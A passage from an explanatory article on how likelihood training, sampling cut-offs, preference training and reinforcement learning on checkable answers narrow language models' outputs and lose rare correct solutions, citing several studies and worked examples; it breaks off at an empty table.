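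The paper tests the effect of length by training transformers, the type of network behind GPT-2, to find paths through graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. KL grew in proportion to the length of the path, while the coverage profile stayed about the same. In 5% of the graphs, the correct path followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. Failures on these graphs raised KL more when the paths were longer. But however badly the model does on these graphs, they can't add more than five percentage points to the coverage profile, because they make up only 5% of the data.

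### Events that the training data miss

For the same reason, a model can have a good coverage profile even if it has completely lost something rare. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that seldom lands heads. The model estimates the probability of heads as the share of heads among the observed tosses. If the true probability is one in a thousand and there are 500 tosses, there is a 61% chance that none of them is heads. The model then gives heads a probability of zero and never generates it, however many samples are drawn.

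If a coin lands heads 0.1% of the time and a model gives heads zero probability, forward KL is infinite, but the coverage profile is at most 0.1% for every N because heads are that rare. By the 3/p rule, it takes about 3,000 tosses to have a 95% chance of seeing heads at least once. An event of probability p can easily be missing from a sample of fewer than about 1/p examples.

A language model can do better than the coin model because it generalizes. It may give a sensible probability to a sentence that is not in its training data if the data contains similar ones. The coin example applies most directly to behaviour that resembles nothing else in the training data.

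The theorem also assumes that the class of models contains the true distribution, which nobody can verify for human text. The theory applies to a particular task only if the training data already contain good solutions reasonably often. The theorem describes the model with the highest likelihood, which real training may not find. For the same simple type of language model, Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary step-by-step training can have worse coverage on longer outputs. Adjusting the size of each training step removes this problem.

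One of the paper's experiments shows tail erosion under maximum likelihood. The researchers trained a transformer on two kinds of graph, mixed 90% to 10%. The correct path followed opposite rules in the two kinds, and telling them apart was too hard for the model. Midway through training, the model covered both. Further training lowered the cross-entropy but moved the model towards the common rule, and coverage of the 10% group got worse. Selecting the version with the lowest cross-entropy would therefore have given poor coverage. The paper proposes selecting a version by comparing how often each one gives examples a much lower probability than the others do.

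### How far the two papers conflict

The artificial-language experiment meets the theorem's first assumption fairly well, since GPT2-medium was learning a language that another GPT2-medium had produced. Under the theory, coverage should keep improving with more data, but the errors levelled off.

This is consistent with the theorem, because the theorem's bound is very loose for networks of this size. GPT2-small has about 110 million parameters, so with 30 million training sentences, d/n is more than 3, while the profile cannot exceed 1. Ordinary training may also have stopped short of the maximum-likelihood model.

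The two papers also measure different things. A sentence that is 26 times too rare adds to the average error, and it counts as a failure in Cov_10 but not in Cov_100. The experiment's 500,000 pairs of probabilities would be enough to calculate the profile directly, which is impossible for human text.

A model can make large errors on individual sequences without reducing its chance of success. Suppose a theorem has 100 correct proofs, each with a probability of one in a thousand. If a model doubles the probability of 50 of them and reduces the probability of the other 50 to almost zero, it still produces a correct proof about 10% of the time. For such cases, Chen and colleagues define a weaker version of their profile based only on the final answer. This version doesn't help someone who needs one of the 50 proofs the model almost never produces.

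The findings are therefore compatible if most of the underestimates are moderate. A base model would then generate most rare sentences somewhat too seldom, so that obtaining them takes more samples, and a small share of them so seldom that sampling them is impractical.

### Cutting the tail during sampling

Operators commonly remove part of the tail themselves when they sample. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the program divides each score by the sampling temperature, raises e to the power of each result, and scales the resulting values so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 gives the model's own probabilities.

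Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level. Both then scale up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use an example with three tokens that have scores of 3, 2 and 0. The methods give these probabilities:

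| | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 87.9% | 11.9% | 0.2% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Nucleus, level 90% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Nucleus, level 70% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the temperature makes the last token 16 times rarer, but it would still appear given enough samples. Top-k and nucleus sampling can remove a token entirely, which also rules out every text that has that token at that point.

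Operators accept this because small risks accumulate over a long text. If each token has a 1% chance of derailing what follows, a text of 500 tokens has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one that does. Since models give bad continuations too much probability, removing unlikely tokens removes many errors. It can also bring some statistics of the text closer to those of natural language. *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity* (2021) found that nucleus sampling matched the growth of vocabulary with text length in natural language more closely than ordinary sampling did.

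But the same arithmetic applies to good text. If 1% of the tokens in good human writing fall below the cut-off, only about 0.7% of 500-token passages contain no such token, and the sampler could never produce the other passages word for word. It might still express the same ideas in more ordinary words, so the damage depends on whether a passage's value lies in its wording or its ideas.

Cao and colleagues measured this tradeoff at temperatures from 0.8 to 0.95. Lower temperatures reduced the excess entropy but raised the log loss on human text, meaning the models covered that text less well. Small and large models needed similar temperatures to remove the excess.

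Better samplers might preserve more rare correct solutions. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues designed one to include good alternatives within a fixed number of samples while staying close to the model's own probabilities. With a mathematics model at a temperature of 0.9, it raised accuracy on a standard set of problems from 53.0% to 71.6%, compared with 56.2% for top-k. But higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the sampler preserves rare correct solutions.

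Cao and colleagues prove that a sampler can, in principle, remove the excess entropy without losing coverage. Their procedure adjusts each token's probability according to how unpredictable the rest of the text would become after it. This could reduce the probability of rare words that lead to incoherent text while preserving that of rare words that lead to sensible text. The proof assumes that a program can learn to predict this future entropy accurately. The procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every possible token at every step.

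## How instruction and preference training narrow a model's answers

A base model only continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which makes it far more useful but also more repetitive. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows three of the short stories a model wrote when asked to begin with "Without a goodbye". In all three, a woman named Elara vanishes and her side of the bed is cold.

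Anyone who samples a model for rare good outputs needs to know whether post-training removes mainly the base model's bad outputs or the rare good ones too.

### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers, written by people or other AI systems, and the model learns to predict the answers by maximum likelihood. This objective is mode-covering, so the variety of the model's output depends on the variety of the answers it learns from. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced an open model's tendency to write about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) that if each request comes with only one answer, a model that fits the data perfectly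 gives that answer all the probability.

Many developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
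3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as.

Under the usual reward model, the chance that a rater prefers answer x to answer y is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of x minus the score of y. That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 80% when x scores 1.39 higher.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims for the same result but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

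### The distribution that training aims for

The penalty in the third step is usually a reverse KL divergence. Write B(x) for the probability of an answer x under the starting model, M(x) for its probability under the model in training, and R(x) for its reward. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible M has a simple formula:

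1. The quantity to maximize is the sum, over all answers, of M(x) × [R(x) − β log(M(x)/B(x))].
2. Since R(x) equals β log e^(R(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm. The sum becomes −β times the sum of M(x) × log[M(x)/(B(x) e^(R(x)/β))].
3. Let Z be the sum of B(x) e^(R(x)/β) over all answers, and let G(x) = B(x) e^(R(x)/β)/Z. The values of G add up to 1, so G is a probability distribution.
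4. The quantity to maximize is now β log Z − β × KL, where KL is the reverse KL divergence of M from G.
5. Training can't change Z, and the divergence is zero only when M equals G. The best model is therefore G.

The ideal distribution, G, gives each answer its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. A flexible enough network could match G exactly. The variety of its answers would then depend only on G, and the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL would not matter.

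GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues study the shape of G in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. For two answers x and y, Z cancels out:

G(x)/G(y) = [B(x)/B(y)] × exp([R(x) − R(y)]/β).

Small differences in reward can therefore become huge differences in probability. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward one becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, a common setting according to the paper, the factor exceeds 10^43.

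The other consequence is that answers with equal rewards, such as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem, keep their original probability ratio. The exponential is 1 for such answers, whatever the value of β. If the starting model gives one of them a much higher probability, the ideal result does too.

### A worked example

Suppose a starting model solves a problem by a common method 39% of the time, solves it by a rare method 1% of the time, and gets it wrong 60% of the time. Wrong answers get a reward of 0, and answers by the common method get a reward of 1. The table shows the ideal result for different rewards for the rare method.

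| Reward for the rare method | β | Common method | Rare method | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 39% | 1% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 0.007% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0.007% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | almost 100% | 1 in 860,000 | almost 0% |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 93.5% | 6.5% | 0.007% |
| 1.1 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 99.8% | almost 0% |

With equal rewards, the wrong answers nearly disappear and the answers become much less varied. The rare method still accounts for one correct answer in 40, so it becomes two and a half times as likely as before. By the 3/p rule, a 95% chance of finding it now takes about 120 samples instead of 300. Variety can therefore fall while a rare good answer becomes easier to find.

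A slightly lower reward for the rare method reverses this when the penalty is weak. At β = 0.01, finding the rare method takes about 2.6 million samples. But if the reward slightly favours the rare method, the same weak penalty makes it the usual answer. Preference training can make exceptional outputs common if they receive a higher reward than ordinary ones.

As with the quantilizer, an output's probability can grow only by a limited factor. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was before training. This limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and more than 10^43 for β = 0.01. Lowering β raises the limit for rare good outputs, but also for harmful outputs that the reward overrates.

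*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the ideal trained model gives every answer a probability above zero if the starting model does, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but a probability above zero can be as small as one in 10^45, and an answer that unlikely will in practice never be sampled.

### When real training narrows further

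Real training may not reach the result the formula predicts. In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across many settings of β, every ordinary run except one ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. The formula predicts only that the original ratio of 1s to 2s persists, so unless the starting model almost never wrote 2, the training itself must have added some narrowing.

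The remedy raises the reward of good answers that are unlikely under the starting model. The program sets a threshold for what counts as good, takes the most likely good answer z in a batch as an anchor, and gives every good answer x the reward R(z) + β[log B(z) − log B(x)]. The extra reward cancels the imbalance in the formula. In the worked example with β = 0.1 and equal rewards, the rare method would get an extra 0.1 × log 39, or about 0.37, and the two methods would be equally likely.

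With this change, many runs of the number experiment produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored between 1.45 and 1.60 on a separate reward model, compared with 1.28 and 1.32 for two standard methods. It also gave a slightly larger number of distinct kinds of answer, but a measure of variety in meaning did not improve.

Rewarding good answers equally therefore need not preserve the starting model's imbalance among them. But the bonus is largest for the strangest answers that meet the threshold, so a reward model that overrates an odd, bad answer would do more harm under this method.

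### Majorities and familiar phrases

The formula also shows that when raters disagree, a β below 1 exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer x to answer y. The reward model learns a reward difference of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If the two answers start out equally likely, x becomes (0.8/0.2)^(1/β) times as likely as y. Slocum and colleagues use this example with β = 0.1, which gives 4^10, or about a million to one, so the model produces the majority's choice 99.9999% of the time. At β = 1 the model would match the raters' 80–20 split, but Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1.

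The same reasoning applies to problem-solving. Raters might favour one approach to geometry over another by 60% to 40%. If the two approaches start out equally likely, the ideal result of training at β = 0.1 would use the minority approach only 1.7% of the time. When only that approach can solve a problem, a 95% chance of trying it at least once requires about 175 samples, compared with six if the model used it 40% of the time.

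Some disagreement between raters is noise, however. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference data they used, and that much of this may be random error. Where it is, favouring the majority cancels out mistakes.

One explanation is that the KL penalty causes the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximizing average reward, which the penalty opposes. The formula supports the second explanation because the highest-reward answers take all the probability as the penalty's weight, β, falls towards zero. Raising β brings the model back towards its starting point.

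Slocum and colleagues object that the penalty uses a single setting to control both the variety of the model's answers and how likely those answers are under the starting model. They propose a separate setting for each, and report that this gives more varied answers and higher accuracy on hard problems with repeated sampling.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to restore variety. One DPO model wrote several stories about a Dr. Amelia, and at a temperature of 1.4 it soon began producing non-words.

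Training on human ratings may narrow a model even when raters agree, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They tested for it with 6,874 pairs in which raters had judged two answers to the same request equally correct. Raters tended to find one answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability, and this held for two different base models.

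The paper models the bias by adding α log B(x) to an answer's true value, where α is the strength of the bias. From its data, it estimates α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other. In the formula for the ideal result, the added term raises the starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, so two equally good answers that start at 39 to 1 end at about 1,500 to 1. Without the bias, they would stay at 39 to 1.

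The estimates of α can't be used directly in this formula because they depend on the rating scale and on log-probabilities averaged per token. Raters may also have found the more typical answers helpful for good reasons that a correctness rating wouldn't capture, such as clearer writing. The evidence supports the claim that raters prefer typical text, but it doesn't show that this preference is entirely a mistake.

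Typicality bias would disadvantage exceptional outputs the most. For an answer that is initially a million times less likely than the usual one to become equally likely, its true value must be higher by (α + β) × log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 × (α + β). With β = 0.1, this difference is 1.4 with no bias (α = 0) and 2.8 if α is also 0.1. If raters cannot recognize exceptional work, a reward model trained on their judgments might not reflect any of this difference.

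### Measuring variety

Researchers measure the variety of a model's answers in several ways, which can disagree. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used four measures:

- Lexical diversity counts distinct word sequences, relative to the number expected if words came up at random.
- Semantic diversity uses another network to place each answer in a space where similar meanings lie close together, then averages the distance between pairs. A value of 0 means that all the answers have the same meaning.
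- Logical diversity uses a classifier to judge whether answers contradict or follow from one another.
- The Vendi Score estimates how many really different answers there are. For 16 answers it ranges from 1, if they are identical, to 16, if they have nothing in common.

On a set of story prompts, post-training raised lexical diversity from 0.23 to 0.80 in one line of models, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more alike, even as their wording became more varied. Researchers who counted only word sequences would have concluded that post-training increased variety.

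None of these measures is very sensitive to the tail. Suppose a model's answers have an average semantic distance of 0.12, and one answer in a thousand is completely unlike the rest. Removing the unusual answers would lower the average by only about 0.002, and a set of sixteen samples would include one of them less than 2% of the time.

### Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety

Karouzos and colleagues applied these measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The researchers compared 13 models with 7 billion parameters on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarization and story writing, and drew 16 answers per prompt.

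All the models started from the same base model. The Think models went through supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other AI systems, then DPO and reinforcement learning. The Instruct models went through the same stages with data from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models went through only reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's, averaged over all 15 tasks.

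| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think models lost most of their variety in supervised fine-tuning, probably because their examples came from only two teachers. The Instruct models lost less at that stage and more in DPO. This is some evidence that the training data matter as well as the method, but the two groups had different starting points. The Instruct models started from a Think model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the Instruct data must have restored some of the variety that model had lost.

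The training stage that reduces variety differs between models. Zhang and colleagues found that the variety score for poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 family fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Liu found that supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it.

The models that lost variety also became much better, and RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it had changed less. An AI judge preferred stories from the final Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but preferred RL-Zero's only about half the time. On a set of school mathematics problems, Think got 93% right with a single answer and Instruct got 80%, compared with 50% to 61% for the RL-Zero models.

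The set-up also provides little information about rare outputs, because the researchers used a temperature of 0.6 and nucleus sampling at 95%, both of which suppress unlikely tokens before any measurement. Their results show how much the common answers differ from one another.

### Removed errors and lost correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether post-training removed only errors or good answers as well. On six tasks with checkable answers, they measured variety across all 16 answers and again across only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed errors, variety among the correct answers would have stayed the same.

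The share of the loss of diversity that remained among correct answers was 83% on tests of following formatting instructions, 57% to 64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems, and less than 10% on another. But the Think models' correct programs were more alike in structure than the base model's, even where the measure of meaning showed little loss.

The variety that remains after training affects how much repeated sampling helps. On the school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had little room to improve, since it was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison used two models that both got about 49% of a set of algebra problems right. Taking the most common answer improved accuracy by 15 points for the model with twice as much variety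 among its correct answers, and by seven points for the other.

However, the calculation excludes problems that the base model solves only once in 16 attempts, because measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two of them. These rarely solved problems matter most here. The study shows that post-training makes correct answers more alike on problems the base model can often solve, but it can't show what happens to solutions that the base model finds once in a thousand attempts.

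### Evidence that the loss is smaller than it looks

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2025) attributes much of the apparent loss of diversity to two effects. Post-training removes irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and it makes answers longer, so that one answer contains information that a base model would spread over several.

A base model might answer a contested question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while a post-trained model gives the arguments for both sides every time. Any measure that compares one answer with another would show a large loss of diversity, even though each reader now gets more information. To detect such cases, *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* used a category for answers that present both sides. The study found little evidence that post-training suppresses useful information.

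Merged answers can't fully explain what Karouzos and colleagues found, because variety also fell among correct solutions to mathematics problems, which usually have one final answer and so nothing to merge. Merging is also less useful for research than for advice, because a brief list of five approaches to a problem can't replace five attempts, one of which might work.

Measures of similarity are hard to interpret, as a dispute over *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) shows. The paper reported that different language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. In its main example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the paper described the results as two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

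In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and found one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, while 23 of the other comparisons appeared in fewer than seven answers each. In a set of answers that the original researchers supplied, 90.2% used a river and 3.3% used weaving. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

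Schaeffer and colleagues also question the original paper's choice to compare answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to differ more. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request exceeded the paper's threshold for high similarity even when the two answers expressed different ideas. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

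Their criticism does more to weaken the evidence for uniformity than to show that a healthy tail exists. Much of the tail came from five models that offered several metaphors to choose from. Of the 617 answers that chose one metaphor, 85.1% used a river. Neither paper collected metaphors from people, so neither shows whether models give rare metaphors less probability than people do.

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people. They measured the chance that two independent answers match or, for computer programs, how similar two answers are on average. They then divided the model's value by the human value, so a ratio above 1 means the model is too repetitive and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied.

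On three large opinion surveys, three of the four post-trained models tested were too repetitive, with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. A ratio below 1 means the model wrote more varied solutions than people did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Supervised fine-tuning therefore doesn't always narrow a model, and can restore variety if the examples are varied.

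A ratio of 1 doesn't show that a model has kept its tail. The chance that two answers match is the sum of the squares of their probabilities, so an answer with a probability of one in a thousand adds only one millionth to that sum. A model could lose many such answers without noticeably changing the ratio.

### Whether rare answers are erased or hidden

A post-trained model may retain information about answers that it almost never gives. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78% of 200 attempts. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 about half the time. When they asked it to choose A with 70% probability and B with 30%, it chose A every time.

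The error here is the share of probability that would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the requested one. Across five tasks that requested a specific distribution, asking for one choice at a time gave average errors between 0.43 and 0.52, even with detailed instructions. But asking the same model to list many samples at once or to state the probabilities gave an average error of 0.03.

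The base models were already unreliable, and post-training made the problem worse. In three model families, the average error was about 0.2 for the base model and between 0.34 and 0.54 for the post-trained one. In OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Further training on code, without instructions, didn't increase the error.

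Raising the temperature would hardly help. In some cases the favoured choice was about 1.2 million (e^14) times as likely as the next one. Recovering a 70–30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

Asking a model to describe the distribution of answers also worked better on real opinions. The researchers gave GPT-4o 100 survey questions and had it answer each one as 100 different people. The pooled answers had an average error of 0.46 against the real survey results. Asking once for the whole distribution reduced the error to 0.22.

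Zhang and colleagues turned the same idea into a method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The user can also ask for answers that each have a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds gave more varied results. When Tulu 3 wrote poems after DPO, verbalized sampling kept about 67% of the base model's variety, compared with 24% for ordinary requests. In creative writing across several models, it made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied.

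These results count against a claim by Karouzos and colleagues that the loss can't be addressed at sampling time alone, since changing the request can evidently restore some variety. They tested the claim mainly by making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning, which lowered accuracy on hard tasks and didn't restore variety.

The probability of a rare answer therefore depends on the request. An answer that a direct request would produce once in a million attempts may appear when the model is asked for a short list of alternatives. But changing the request also changes the base distribution for mild optimization. If a quantilizer selects from answers to a request for unusual ideas, its limit on harm is relative to those answers, which may be riskier than ordinary ones.

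After strong enough training, asking a model for a different kind of answer no longer works well. Dierking and colleagues trained models to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual choice over the interests of the group. The models soon gave that side's answer by default. As training continued, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to, both on familiar topics and on topics absent from the training data.

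Most of these failures occurred on questions where the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on that recognition task alone restored much of the lost ability and left the default answers mostly unchanged. The models may therefore have retained the ability even though requests did not elicit it, but the extra training might also have retaught part of it.

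All of these tests used short answers, such as a number, an opinion or a short poem. A model that can list the American states with sensible probabilities has learned a distribution over short, familiar names. To recover a rare research result this way, it would have to write out the work itself, and listing alternatives helps only if the model can produce a good result.

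## How reinforcement learning on checkable answers loses rare correct solutions

In mathematics and programming, a program often checks the answers, so raters' preference for familiar text no longer matters and every correct answer earns the same reward. Training on these rewards makes models much more accurate on a single attempt. But in several experiments, the trained model solved fewer problems than its base model when both had hundreds of attempts per problem, so some rare correct solutions must have become rarer.

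### Training on groups of answers

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm for it, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. In mathematics it usually checks only the final answer, and in programming it runs the code on test cases.
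3. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each wrong answer's is −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

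### More correct answers, fewer solved problems

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, they tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, a hard American competition. They also tested programming and problems that include pictures.

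The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

The gap grew with training. Qwen2.5-7B trained on 2,000 competition problems, and the table shows the share of 821 other problems it solved as training progressed.

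| Training steps | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps produced most of the gain at one attempt, with little loss at 256. The next 300 steps raised the score at one attempt by 3.2 points but lowered it at 256 attempts by 4.4. Training does not always cause such a loss, since models trained with three of the study's six algorithms scored slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on these problems.

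Yue and colleagues also found that all 19 AIME problems that a trained model solved were among the 23 that its base model solved. They concluded that training mostly helps a model find solutions the base model could already produce. When they raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

### Whether the extra solutions are lucky guesses

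A model can reach a correct final answer by bad reasoning, and more attempts give it more chances to do so. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), Wen and colleagues make an objection of this kind: they judge the reasoning as well as the answer, and argue that RLVR does improve the reasoning.

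Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model solved. On school arithmetic, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that a model could guess, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. The AIME sample is tiny, but the same reversal appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. Lucky guesses probably explain some, but not all, of the base models' advantage.

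*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that if the starting model doesn't choose the correct method often enough, training can reinforce a flawed method that sometimes gives the right answer.

### Why a rare solution may get no reinforcement

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calls the reversal pass@k inversion and attributes it to missing evidence. If the base model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it finds at least one correct solution in 256 attempts 92% of the time. But a group of eight attempts contains no correct solution 92.3% of the time (0.99^8).

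When a group contains no correct answer, all its advantages are zero, so it doesn't reinforce the wrong answers or help preserve the correct ones. But updates on other problems change the same network and concentrate its answers on fewer solutions. If those updates cut the probability of a correct solution to 0.001, 99.2% of groups of eight samples will not contain it, and the model is even less likely to recover it.

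A training run can easily miss a rare correct solution. Twenty passes through the problems, with eight answers each time, give 160 answers per problem. If the probability of a correct answer stays at 0.01, there is a 20% chance that all 160 are wrong. At 0.001, the chance is 85%.

The exact optimum of KL-regularized training would make rare correct solutions more common. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), so with β = 0.1 a success rate of 1% would rise to 99.6%, and the rate would not fall on any problem the model can sometimes solve. But that formula averages over every possible answer, including those that are never sampled, and it adjusts each problem separately. Real training uses only sampled answers, and an update on one problem affects the others. Updates on a problem still favour its rare correct solution on average, because a sampled group that contains the solution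 raises its probability strongly, but the solution can lose probability before such a group is sampled.

Zhou simplifies the end of training to two outcomes for each problem, in which the model settles on either correct solutions or wrong ones. Suppose that 100 problems each have a success rate of 1%, and the model settles on correct solutions for half of them and wrong solutions for the rest. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 1% to 50%, while the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%. This happens because settling on wrong solutions lowers a problem's success rate by only 1 percentage point at one attempt, but by 92 points at 256.

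### Zhou's experiment

To test this account, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and drew 256 answers per problem from each model. Zhou also sorted 3,000 problems into four classes by the base model's success rate:

- Solved easily: above 60% at one attempt.
- Reachable: from 10% to 60%.
- Boundary: below 10%, but with a better than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. This corresponds to a success rate between about 0.2% and 10%.
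- Out of reach: at most a 40% chance of success in 256 attempts.

If the account is right, the losses should fall mainly on boundary problems. Zhou's remedy, anchoring, therefore sorts problems by drawing eight answers to each from the unchanged base model. If at least one answer is correct, training proceeds as usual. If none is, the program replaces the reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model on that problem. The penalty applies to about 70% of problems.

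On separate test problems, ordinary GRPO scored 25.1% with one attempt and 68.3% with 256, averaged over three training runs. With anchoring, the scores were 29.0% and 73.0%. The anchoring penalty is a reverse KL divergence, although Zhou calls it forward. The program estimates it from the trained model's own answers, so it can keep a rare solution from disappearing but can't bring back one that the model no longer produces.

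The paper's figures have two serious problems. Zhou reports that GRPO lost 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, and that anchoring cut this to 91. But Zhou gives the losses over all problems as only 201 and 73, and a subset can't lose more problems than the whole set. Zhou also presents every score as a direct measurement, yet the scores for the base model and the first GRPO run match those in Yue and colleagues to the decimal, at both one and 256 attempts on two benchmarks. Independent training runs would almost never agree so closely. The arithmetic of the mechanism is still valid, but the experiment adds little support for the mechanism until someone explains these figures.

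### How large the losses are

Yang tested this more carefully, first examining nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. For all four, the starting model visibly overtook the trained one after 25 to 74 attempts. Only one of the nine models passed a statistical test for a reversal, and that narrow result was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. But many of these comparisons were too small to settle the question. One had only a 21% chance of detecting a real loss of the estimated size.

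Limits on answer length also distorted the comparisons, because an answer that is cut off counts as wrong. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one starting model's answers and 12.2% of its trained version's. This difference hid a reversal that appeared when the limit was 32,000 tokens.

Yang then used the longer limit to test four models on 1,060 new competition problems. One of the models was ProRL, which Liu and colleagues (2025) had trained for unusually long to expand what it could solve. The table gives the change from the starting model in percentage points.

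| Trained model | Parameters | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
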